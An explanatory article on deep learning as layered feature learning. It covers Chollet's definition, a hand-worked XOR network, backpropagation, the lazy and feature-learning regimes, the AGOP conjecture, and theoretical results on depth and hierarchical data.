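# Deep learning as layered feature learning rather than brain mimicry: what the description means and where it misleads

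## What does it mean to say that a network learns features in layers?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind chatbots, image generators and most speech recognition. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In deep learning, the system is an artificial neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Many people who build such networks prefer to describe them as a mathematical method for turning data, step by step, into more useful forms. Popular writers often claim instead that deep learning works as the brain does, a likeness that the word "neural" suggests.

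François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, gives a well-known version of that description in *What is deep learning*, the first chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*. He defines deep learning as an approach that emphasises "learning successive layers of increasingly meaningful representations". "Deep" refers to the number of layers, not to depth of understanding, and he thinks "layered representations learning" would have been an equally good name. Chollet grants that some central ideas came partly from what researchers knew about the brain, but he writes that "deep learning models are not models of the brain" and sees no evidence that the brain learns by anything like their mechanism. He advises beginners to forget the biology and think of deep learning as "a mathematical framework for learning representations from data".

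The wording has hardly changed in eight years. All of these phrases already appear in the first edition, Manning's *What is deep learning?* (2017). The third edition (2025), which Chollet wrote with Matthew Watson, adds that the early inspiration came in particular from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes visual input. In *Deep Learning with Python*'s *Conclusion*, Chollet more bluntly calls "neural network" "an extremely misleading name" because the models are "neither neural nor networks".

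Chollet rejects the brain only as an explanation of how the models work. He writes that whether the brain also stores meaning as positions in a geometric space is "an entirely separate question", and he still uses human perception to illustrate what networks do. In *Deep Learning with Python*'s *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, he writes that most people who have seen thousands of bicycles cannot draw one from memory, because the brain has kept the concept and dropped the details, much as a network does with a photograph.

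### Representations and features

A representation is a way of encoding data. A computer can store a colour picture as amounts of red, green and blue, or as hue, saturation and brightness. Picking out the red pixels is easier with the first encoding, and making the picture less saturated is easier with the second. The choice of encoding therefore affects how much work remains for the next step, even though the picture is the same. In a neural network, the representation of an input at a given layer is the list of numbers the network has turned it into by that point. A feature is a property of the input that those numbers encode and that later steps can use, such as an edge in a photograph or the topic of a sentence.

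Engineers used to design features by hand. To read handwritten digits, a programmer might count closed loops, since an 8 has two, a 6 has one and a 7 has none. This works until someone writes a 6 without closing the loop, and the programmer has to add a rule and check how it interacts with every earlier rule. Support vector machines, which displaced neural networks in the 1990s, automated only part of this work. A person typically chose the function that defined a new representation of the input, and training found the boundary between the classes.

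Deep learning also leaves the choice of features to the training process. Chollet's usual example is ImageNet, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The 2011 winner used classical computer vision and had the right label among its five best guesses 74.3% of the time. In 2012 a deep network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto reached 83.6%. The nine-point gap does not measure the value of learned features alone, because the network also relied on graphics chips that made training at that scale practical.

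### Layers, weights and loss

The network that opens *Deep Learning with Python*'s *Mathematical building blocks* is small enough to describe completely. It reads handwritten digits. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels goes in as 784 numbers. The first layer has 512 units, and each unit multiplies every one of the 784 numbers by a weight of its own, adds up the products together with one further adjustable number (the offset), and replaces the result by zero if it is negative. That last operation has the name relu: relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. The number that comes out is the unit's activation for this picture. In symbols, with x for the input, W for the table of weights and b for the offsets, the layer computes

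output = relu(Wx + b).

Together, the 512 activations are the picture's new representation. The second layer computes ten weighted sums of these activations and converts the sums into ten probabilities, one for each digit.

A layer is one step, a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear function. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a network of depth n as computing fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where each f is a layer. The last is the output layer, and the others are hidden layers. The digit reader has depth two. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, people use "layer" for a larger block made up of an attention step, which moves information between the words of a text, followed by a small network of the kind just described.

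Counting offsets among the weights, the digit reader has 407,050 of them. They start as small random numbers, and at that stage the 512 activations mean nothing useful. Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct digit. It then needs to know which way to move each weight. Chollet's example is a single weight with the value 0.3, at which the loss is 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.35 raises the loss to 0.6, and lowering it to 0.25 lowers the loss to 0.4. The loss therefore climbs by about 2 for each unit of weight, and the weight should go down. Gradient descent is the general form of this rule:

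new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss.

With a step size of 0.025, the weight moves from 0.3 to 0.25. Testing each weight separately would take two runs of the network per weight, or more than 800,000 runs for one round of adjustments. Calculus can supply the slope of every operation in the chain, so a single backward pass through the layers gives the slope for every weight.

After five passes through 60,000 training pictures, the digit reader correctly classifies 98.9% of them and 97.8% of new pictures. No one specifies what the 512 hidden units should respond to. The loss depends only on the ten outputs, so any features the hidden units learn are a by-product of reducing it.

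### A worked example: XOR

A much smaller problem, XOR ("exclusive or"), shows what a change of representation achieves. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book that a single layer of artificial neurons cannot compute it. As O'Reilly's *Your Deep Learning Journey* recounts, the book also showed that several layers remove the limit, but only the negative result became widely known, and most researchers gave up on neural networks for the next two decades.

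The proof that one linear step fails takes a few lines. A linear function of two inputs has the form f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Picture the four possible inputs as the corners of a square and add up the values of f at opposite corners:

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2b

f(0,1) + f(1,0) = w₁ + w₂ + 2b

For any linear function f of two inputs, f(0,0) + f(1,1) equals f(0,1) + f(1,0), whatever the weights. XOR requires the first sum to be 0 + 0 and the second to be 1 + 1, so f cannot compute it. It does not help to add a cut-off, so that the answer is 1 whenever f exceeds some threshold t and 0 otherwise. The second sum would then have to be greater than 2t and the first at most 2t, but the sums are equal.

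Now put a hidden layer with two units in between:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output step is a linear function, the same kind that failed on x₁ and x₂, but it succeeds here because its inputs are h₁ and h₂. On these four cases, h₁ counts the ones and h₂ is active only when both inputs are 1, so the output is the number of ones, minus two when both inputs are 1. The hidden layer has moved the corners of the square. It maps (0,1) and (1,0), which need the same answer, to the same point, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The other two inputs land on the line h₁ = 2h₂, which doesn't pass through that point. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of university lecture notes, calls it the principle "underlying all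 of deep learning" that a suitable representation makes a hard problem easy.

The network needs relu to compute this function. Without it, the output would be (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which simplifies to 2 − (x₁ + x₂), again a linear function and wrong for (0,0). A network of any size reduces to a single linear layer if it has no nonlinear step. For example, two such layers compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), a single layer with different weights.

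The example also suggests that "more meaningful" in Chollet's definition is best taken as "easier for the remaining steps to use". The hidden layer adds no information about the answer, because x₁ and x₂ already determine it. It even loses some information, since nobody can tell from h₁ and h₂ which of the two inputs was the 1. But the information is now in a form from which a linear step can compute the answer. The same is true of the digit reader, whose hidden layer cannot contain anything about the digit that was not in the pixels. Chollet's own explanation supports this reading, since he describes the information as increasingly purified, "that is, useful with regard to some task".

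*Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2020) reproduces this network from the textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, who wrote the weights down themselves, so the example does not show learning. An engineer could get the same effect through old-style feature design, by supplying the product x₁x₂ as a third input, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is also XOR.

### Three claims in one description

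Taken apart, the phrase about successive layers of increasingly meaningful representations makes three claims:

- (a) Training produces the intermediate representations; no engineer designs them.
- (b) Later layers build on earlier ones, so that their features are combinations of features the network has already computed.
- (c) Representations grow more abstract with depth, moving away from particular pixels or words and towards general categories.

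Any of these can hold where another fails, though people tend to accept or reject them together. In the XOR network, the output builds on the hidden units, but a person chose every weight, so (b) holds without (a). A hand-written program that finds strokes, counts the loops they form and then names the digit satisfies (b) and (c), also without learning. The digit reader is the opposite case. Training produced all 512 of its hidden features, but each is computed directly from the raw pixels, so none combines other hidden features. Adding layers does not guarantee such combinations. The formula for a deep network ensures only that each layer receives the previous layer's output, and a relu layer with suitable weights can pass that output along unchanged.

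Claim (a) is also a matter of degree, because people choose the network's design and training searches only among the functions that design allows. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images until recently, the designer decides that the same small filter will scan every part of the picture, and training determines what the filter detects. Chollet writes in *Deep Learning with Python* that deep learning "completely automates" feature engineering, but he also writes in the concluding chapter that a network's architecture encodes assumptions about the structure of the data.

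*Deep Learning with Python* (Chollet, 2017) argues that layers should learn together. One could instead train a first layer alone, freeze it, then train a second on top, but Chollet says that adding layers this way brings quickly diminishing returns, because the best first layer for a three-layer model is not the best first layer for a one-layer model. When all layers train at once, later features adjust to changes in the earlier features they depend on. This is a plausible explanation of how layers could come to build on one another, but it doesn't measure how far they do so in any particular network.

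To support (c), Chollet took a small convolutional network that had learned to tell dogs from cats, gave it one photograph of a cat, and plotted the activations of nine successive layers. The publisher, Manning, summarises the usual pattern as edges and colours in the early layers, simple textures in the middle, and cues such as "eye" and "ear" near the end. From the plots, Chollet concludes that growing abstraction is "an important universal characteristic" of what deep networks learn. One photograph in one classifier can illustrate this pattern but cannot establish that it is universal. The pattern is also most expected in a classifier, because the target, the label "cat", is itself abstract. A network that turns noisy images into sharp ones learns its weights by the same procedure and can have as many layers, but its last layer has to produce pixels rather than an abstract label.

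## How does training turn random weights into features?

The digit reader's loss depends only on its outputs, so a hidden unit can improve only if information about the output errors reaches the weights that feed it. The backward pass, or backpropagation, carries that information. The procedure dates from the 1970s, but few people appreciated its importance before a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, according to *How the backpropagation algorithm works* in Neural Networks and Deep Learning.

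### The backward pass

A unit's error, in the technical sense, is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's weighted sum, before relu or another nonlinear function applies: how fast the loss would rise if the sum rose slightly. For an output unit without a nonlinear function and the loss ½(output − target)², the error is just output − target. The errors of every earlier layer follow from those of the layer after it:

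error at layer l = (transposed weights of layer l+1 × error at layer l+1) × slope of the nonlinear function at layer l.

Transposing a table of weights swaps its rows and columns, so the numbers that carried activations forward now carry errors backward (whether a brain could do the same is a matter of dispute). The last factor applies unit by unit. For relu it is 1 when the weighted sum is positive and 0 when it is negative, so a unit that was inactive for some input receives no error from that input. One more multiplication gives what gradient descent needs:

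slope of the loss for a weight = activation entering through that weight × error of the unit it feeds.

The smallest network with a hidden layer has two weights, y = w₂·relu(w₁·x). Take x = 1, a target of 1, and 0.5 for both weights. The hidden activation is 0.5, the output is 0.25 and the loss is ½ × 0.75², or about 0.281. The backward pass then runs as follows:

- error at the output: 0.25 − 1 = −0.75
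- slope for w₂: 0.5 × (−0.75) = −0.375
- error at the hidden unit: w₂ × (−0.75) × 1 = −0.375
- slope for w₁: 1 × (−0.375) = −0.375

With a step size of 0.1, both weights move from 0.5 to 0.5375. The output rises to about 0.289 and the loss falls to about 0.253. Further steps take both weights towards 1, where the output is correct.

The error was multiplied by w₂ before it reached w₁. If w₂ had been 0.05, the slope for w₁ would have been only −0.049, about an eighth of its former size, even though the output would have been further from the target. If w₂ had been zero, w₁ would not have changed until w₂ did. Training therefore develops a hidden feature only as far as later layers use it. The slope for w₂ also depends on w₁, through the hidden activation.

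### Fitting data with nearly fixed features

Training can bring the loss down without changing the features much. Start the same network at w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.025. The output is again 0.25, but now the slope for w₂ is −7.5 and the slope for w₁ is −0.019, so almost all the movement is in w₂. If the steps are very small, the difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout training, which determines where each run ends:

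| Start (w₁, w₂) | First output | End (w₁, w₂) | w₁² + w₂², start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 2 |
| 10, 0.025 | 0.25 | 10.0005, 0.1 | 100.00, 100.02 |

Both runs fit the target. The hidden activation doubles in the first run but stays at 10 in the second, where the change in output comes entirely from the output weight.

The second run is a miniature of the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move relative to their size and the internal representations stay nearly as they were at the start. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, contrast it with the rich or feature-learning regime, in which the representations change during training. A lazy network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights:

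output ≈ starting output + sum over all weights of (slope of the output for that weight × change in the weight).

The random starting weights fix these slopes, and the slopes then serve as the features, one for each weight. Training only decides how much of each to add. This makes the network equivalent to a kernel method, the family to which support vector machines belong. A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input from the training examples, and gives more influence to those that a chosen similarity function, the kernel, rates as similar. For a lazy network the function is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018:

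K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (slope of the output at x × slope of the output at x′).

The kernel measures how strongly a small training step on x′ moves the output for x. In the two-weight network, the slopes of the output with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂x and w₁x, so at x = x′ = 1 the kernel is w₁² + w₂², which is shown in the last column of the table. It quadruples in the first run and changes by 0.02% in the second.

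The kernel K also determines how fast this network learns. With very small steps, the network's output changes at a rate of K × (target − output). If K is constant, the remaining error shrinks by the same fraction in each unit of time. In the feature-learning regime, K grows during training, so learning follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, rises rapidly and then levels off.

Dominé and colleagues note that the lazy regime does not fully explain how well networks with standard starting weights handle new data, although whether learned features do better than fixed ones depends on the data. The regime also matters for Chollet's description, because a lazy network can have many layers and a low training loss while having hardly learned any representations.

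### What decides between the regimes

The scale of the initial weights affects how much the features change during training. In a network with many units, positive and negative contributions cancel, so the weights can all be large while the output is close to zero. Changing each weight by a tiny fraction is then enough to fit the targets. Small initial weights have to grow many times over, which changes the features.

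The balance between layers also matters, since both runs in the table start from the same output. Dominé and colleagues describe this balance with a number λ, which for the two-weight network is w₂² − w₁². At λ = 0 the network is in the feature-learning regime, while a large imbalance can make it lazy even if its weights are small overall. Their exact solutions for two-layer linear networks cover the range in between, but require whitened inputs (uncorrelated and equally scaled) and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. The transition between regimes depends on the network's shape as well as on λ.

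In a wider network, more units share any change in the output. Suppose 10,000 hidden units feed one output and training has to raise this output by 1. If the designer divides the sum of their contributions by 100, the square root of the width, each unit's contribution needs to rise by only about 0.01. As the width grows towards infinity, this change shrinks towards zero and training becomes exactly lazy. If the designer instead divides by the width itself, 10,000, each contribution has to rise by about 1, and each unit's feature changes noticeably however wide the network is.

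This choice of divisor is part of a network's parametrisation. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the standard parametrisation, in which all weights scale as one over the square root of the width, with μP (maximal update parametrisation), in which the output weights scale as one over the width. The neural tangent kernel therefore does not rule out feature learning in very wide networks.

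μP does not fix how much the features change, either. Bauer and colleagues compared ordinary deep networks with recurrent networks, which apply the same weights again at every time step. When the learning signal was weak relative to the randomness in the weights, the two types learned the same representations, which already differed from lazy ones. Above a threshold, only the recurrent networks developed representations that were correlated across time steps.

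*Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in an Analytically Solvable Model* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024) adds each layer's learning rate and the output scale to the list of factors. The model in the paper can learn features through alignment, disalignment or rescaling, none of which occurs in its kernel regime.

### Strong correlations come first

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out which features form in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but its training is nonlinear because the update to each layer depends on the weights of the others. This makes it a useful model of how training proceeds, though not of what depth can compute.

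With whitened inputs, the data affect learning only through the correlations between inputs and desired outputs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table of correlations into separate patterns. Each pattern links one direction in the input to one direction in the output and has a strength s. From suitable starting weights, each pattern has its own pair of effective weights, a into the hidden layer and b out of it, and the pairs do not interact. Every pair then trains like the two-weight network above, with s as its target. When a and b are equal, the kernel a² + b² is the same as 2ab, so the product u = ab follows

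rate of change of u = 2u(s − u).

The time a pattern takes to learn is roughly proportional to 1/s, so a strong pattern can be learned well before a weak one. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, both start at u = 0.001, and time is measured in units of one over the learning rate, the strong pattern reaches half its strength after 1.04 units, when the weak one is still below 1% of its own. The weak pattern needs 3.45 units to get halfway. In a lazy network with whitened inputs, K is constant and the same for both patterns, so they would get halfway at the same time. In this setting, then, the network learns the strong correlations first because it is learning features.

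The size of the hidden layer limits how many patterns the network keeps. If there are fewer hidden units than patterns, the trained network keeps only the strongest patterns, one for each unit.

The derivation relies on specially chosen starting weights, so Saxe and colleagues compared its predictions with simulations. They used 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well. A network with a nonlinear function, tanh, in its hidden layer did too, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

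Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how a single step of gradient descent changes every layer of a linear network, in the limit of infinite width and with a parametrisation that allows feature learning. Before the step, inputs are as similar to one another at every layer as they are in the raw data. The step adds one component to these similarities, which reflects how the inputs relate to the targets. Its size at layer l is proportional to l(l+1)(2l+1)/6, or 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers, so deeper layers change more. This result covers only the first step. For nonlinear networks, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a simplified model in which each layer in turn picks out the directions most correlated with the label.

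### The average gradient outer product

Saxe and colleagues started from the equations of training. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, instead looked for a regularity in trained nonlinear networks. Take a layer with weight table W and incoming activations h. For each training example, let g be the list of slopes of the network's output with respect to h. They conjectured that, after training,

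WᵀW ∝ (average over the training examples of g gᵀ)^α.

The quantity in brackets is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Each diagonal entry is the average squared slope of the output with respect to one incoming activation, so it measures how much a small change in that activation changes the output. The matching entry of WᵀW is the sum of the squared weights the layer applies to that activation. The off-diagonal entries do the same for pairs of activations. In words, a trained layer gives the most weight to whatever most influences the network's output. The original conjecture had no exponent, but later work allows a power α, commonly ½.

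The exponent α can be derived from a simple linear network. If the network has L layers, each with the same single weight w, the slope of its output is w^L, its AGOP is w^(2L), and the first layer's WᵀW is w². Raising the AGOP to the power α = 1/L therefore gives WᵀW. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved this relation for deep linear networks of any width whose layers start out balanced, as in the λ = 0 case above. With weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, even unbalanced networks approach the relation during training.

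To test the conjecture on nonlinear networks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. They started the first layer close to zero and removed the initial weights before comparing, which reduces the influence of the random start and probably raises the correlation. In networks trained to detect traits such as smiling or wearing a necktie in photographs of faces, the first-layer correlations were at least 0.97. The version published in Science in 2024, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, extends the evidence to convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer language models.

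One of the face networks was 90.8% accurate at judging whether a person was wearing lipstick. Its AGOP highlighted the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in all test pictures with those of one person, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points. When they did the same with the eyes, it fell by 27.2 points, which confirmed that the network relied on the part of the picture its AGOP had highlighted.

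A correlation measured after training could be a side effect of whatever forms the features. Better evidence comes from using the AGOP in a method that does not otherwise learn features. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel method, computes the AGOP of the fitted function, and uses it to stretch the inputs along influential directions and shrink them along others. It then repeats these steps. The usual update, described in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), takes the square root of the AGOP. No step needs backpropagation through layers. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 85.1% for this method on 120 tabular datasets, compared with 83.7% for the same kernel with fixed features.

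Researchers now also use recursive feature machines to monitor and steer AI models. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) gives exact formulas for the linear version's learned representation after every cycle, provided the inputs vary equally in all directions.

Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, found that these machines did markedly worse than neural networks on arithmetic problems when the training labels contained errors, some classes were much more common than others, or the numbers were encoded in a complicated way. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap. The AGOP update therefore captures part of what a network does with its data. This fits the team's own description, in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?*, of a mechanism that explains "at least some" of how networks select what matters.

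### Where the relation fails

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that even in ordinary networks, the match between the two sides is typically high but imperfect, and that it varies with the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) proves that gradient descent produces the underlying alignment early in training in specific high-dimensional settings. No proof can cover all networks, because there are counterexamples.

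Tansley and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that WᵀW, computed from the first-layer weights W, is proportional to some positive power α of the average gradient outer product (AGOP). A network with two hidden units computes relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. Each unit takes one input with weight 1, so WᵀW is the same in every direction. But the AGOP is three times as large along the direction where x₁ and x₂ rise together as along the direction where one rises and the other falls, and no positive α makes those two values equal. Adding a third hidden unit that takes x₁ + x₂ but has an output weight of zero leaves the function unchanged, yet the relation now holds exactly, with α = 1. Whether it holds therefore depends on how the weights represent the function, not just on the function itself.

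Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a case in which training itself leads to a mismatch. The target was 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 training examples were the single point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point, changing x₃ or x₄ alone has no effect because the other is zero, so the AGOP consists almost entirely of x₁ and x₂. The rare exceptions still force the network to learn x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times larger, and most of the weight goes to x₃ and x₄. The cosine similarity between the two sides, which is 1 for a perfect match, was below 0.068.

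Their alternative follows from the condition for training to stop. In a network trained with weight decay of strength λ (here unrelated to the balance between layers), the pull of the decay on every weight eventually balances the slope of the loss. Multiplying this balance by Wᵀ gives, for n training examples,

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) × sum over the examples of (slope of the loss with respect to h) × hᵀ.

The right-hand side combines an error signal from the backward pass with an activation from the forward pass, as every weight update does. In the experiment where the AGOP failed, this formula reached a cosine similarity of 0.994. The formula also helps explain why the AGOP usually works. Boix-Adsera and colleagues showed that, for a common class of kernels, the AGOP and a close variant of their formula are sums over the same pairs of training examples and differ only in how they weight each pair.

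However, the new formula is exact only once training has converged. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its correlation with the weights stayed low for most of training and rose sharply near the end. The formula constrains the features of a finished network but gives little information about how training produced them from random weights.

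## What does adding layers make easier to learn?

A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy if the layer is wide enough. Cybenko proved this in 1989, as *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) recounts. The argument for more layers therefore has to be that they reduce the number of units a network needs to compute a function or the number of examples it needs to learn one.

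### The cost in units

In a shallow network with one input, each relu unit in the hidden layer adds at most one kink to the graph of the output, at the point where the unit switches on. The graph is straight between kinks, so n hidden units give at most n + 1 straight pieces.

Composing functions multiplies the pieces instead. The tent function

t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − ½)

takes two units. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Apply it again to its own output and the graph has two teeth, because t(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1 once on the way up and once on the way down. Each further application doubles the number of teeth. After 20 applications the graph has 2²⁰ straight pieces. A deep network computes this function with 40 hidden units, two in each of 20 layers, while a single hidden layer needs more than a million.

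*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) turned this idea into a general theorem. For every whole number k, there is a relu network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs by at least 1/64, averaged over the unit cube, from that of any relu network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network cannot match it even with a million units. The proof limits how often a network's output can oscillate. This limit has the number of units as its base and the number of layers as its exponent, so adding layers raises it far more than adding units. A function with few oscillations must then miss most of the oscillations of a function with many. Telgarsky also cites a result by Eldan and Shamir for more ordinary depths, which shows an exponential gap between two-layer and three-layer networks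 when the input has many dimensions.

The deep network is compact because it repeats one small module. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the network needs only d + 4 distinct parameters for an input of d dimensions. But few practical tasks look like a sawtooth with a million pieces. The theorem also establishes only that a good deep network exists, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this does not prove training would find it.

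How much depth helps also depends on how one measures the size of a network. Each application of the tent doubles the steepness of the graph, which reaches about a million after 20. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures the size of the weights instead of the number of units. By that measure, the network needed to produce the sawtooth grows exponentially with the number of applications, whatever its depth, and extra layers bring little or no benefit.

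### The cost in examples

A stronger case for depth would use data that resemble natural data in some way and would count training examples. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, designed artificial tasks for this purpose, which they named the Random Hierarchy Model. It builds every input from its label downwards:

1. Start with one of n_c classes. Each class has m rules, and each rule replaces the class with a different string of s high-level features. Pick a rule at random.
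2. Each of these features has m rules of its own, which replace it with strings of s lower-level features. Again pick one at random for each feature.
3. Continue until there have been L rounds of replacement. The input is the resulting string of d = s^L symbols.

The researchers also draw the rules at random, but they do so only once and keep them for the whole task. Strings that stand for the same feature are synonyms, so swapping one for another never changes the class. No string stands for two different features, so the input always determines the class. A picture has a roughly similar structure. For example, a face has eyes and a mouth, which are made of edges. The network receives only the final symbols and the class, not the levels in between.

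Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers learned the task from about

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

examples, and fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results. Networks with one hidden layer needed a sizeable share of all the inputs that exist, of which there are

P_max = n_c · m^((d − 1)/(s − 1)).

Suppose there are 8 classes, 8 possible symbols at every level, 8 rules for each symbol, and strings of length two. Every possible string of symbols is then a valid input, and the formulas give:

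| Levels L | Symbols per input | Possible inputs | Examples for a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | about 281 trillion | 32,768 |

Each new level squares the number of possible inputs but multiplies the number of examples a deep network needs by only eight. Shallow networks were tested only with two levels, so the estimate that they would need some fixed share of 16.8 million examples at three levels is an extrapolation. However, Cagnetta and colleagues set them an easier target, requiring an error 30% below that of guessing, compared with 90% below for deep networks.

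The formula for P* can be explained by how many examples a learner needs to identify synonyms by counting. Synonyms are interchangeable, so within any class they occur equally often. In the three-level case, a class can produce the first pair of symbols through 8³ = 512 sequences of choices, spread over 64 possible pairs. Each pair has 8 sequences on average, with random variation of about 1/√8, or 35%. This variation is the signal, since it makes some pairs more typical of one class than of another. Among P training examples, about P/512 combine a given pair with a given class, which leaves sampling noise of about 1/√(P/512). The signal equals the noise when P/512 = 8, or P = 4,096. With letters in place of numbers, the same calculation gives n_c·m^L.

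Cagnetta and colleagues also checked whether trained networks treat synonyms alike. They replaced strings in the input with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed, compared with the difference between two unrelated inputs. The changes became small at about the training-set size the network needed to learn the task. Swapping synonyms at the lowest level had little effect from the second layer on, swapping them at the next level had little effect from the third layer on, and so on. In these networks, later layers build on earlier ones, and each layer discards details that no longer matter for the class.

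Depth alone was not enough, since deep networks in the lazy regime still needed exponentially many training examples even when their architecture matched the hierarchy. Feature-learning networks did too when the researchers chose the rules so that single strings carried no information about the class. Their error then stayed close to chance even when the training set contained more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when there were more than two symbols.

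It is hard to know how closely real data follow this pattern. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature. They estimated that learning would take roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody measured the levels or synonyms in the photographs, so the agreement is only a rough check.

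### Proofs that training finds the hierarchy

Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved the experimental result for deep networks in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026). They showed that a convolutional network with L layers can learn the random hierarchy model from roughly m^L examples, up to factors that grow more slowly, and in a reasonable number of gradient steps.

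Their network trains one layer at a time, starting at the input. The first layer learns to predict the class from only the first string of s symbols. It can't predict the class well from one string, but its best output is a list of probabilities, one for each class, and synonyms produce the same list. The layer then computes such a list for every string in the input. The next layer takes these lists in place of the symbols, passes them through a fixed random nonlinear function that keeps different lists distinct, and learns to predict the class in the same way. The training data doesn't label the intermediate features, and the network doesn't recover them exactly, but the lists are good enough substitutes.

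The theorem requires the designer to know s, so that the network groups the symbols correctly. Every symbol must have exactly m rules, no string may stand for two symbols, and no string may be too rare. Most importantly, strings that are not synonyms must differ in their class probabilities by at least about m^(−l/2) at level l, counted from the class downwards. Ren and colleagues showed that randomly drawn rules satisfy this condition with high probability in one range of settings. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still supported only by experiments and heuristic arguments.

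In this task, the features that help a single layer predict the class are also the ones the next layer needs, so Chollet's objection to training layers one at a time does not apply.

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proved a similar result for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Each example can have many labels. The simplest labels, such as "curved line" or "dark region", are easy functions of the input, and the harder ones are easy functions of simpler labels. The training data doesn't identify which labels are simple, but layer-by-layer training learns them in order. Each level of the hierarchy takes several layers, because the network must predict the simpler labels confidently before it can use them to learn harder ones. The target functions can be very deep, whereas earlier proofs of this kind covered only functions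 that a shallow circuit can compute.

The theorem's demanding assumption is that every training example comes with all of its labels. Daniely acknowledges that a photograph in a real dataset usually has only one, such as "dog" without "animal". The theorem therefore covers a case in which people supply the intermediate steps but not their order. Daniely suggests that the internet did something similar for large models by providing a huge number of labels, from very simple to very complex, though the proof does not establish this.

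Practitioners normally train all layers together, and *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) analyses that case. Each input consists of d^K numbers drawn from a normal distribution and arranged in nested groups of d. The function to be learned has K layers, each of which replaces every group with a weighted sum and then applies a nonlinear function. A network of the same form recovers all the weights from about d^(K−1) examples when all its layers learn at the same speed. Bruna also proved that, under further conditions, shallow networks approximate these functions poorly.

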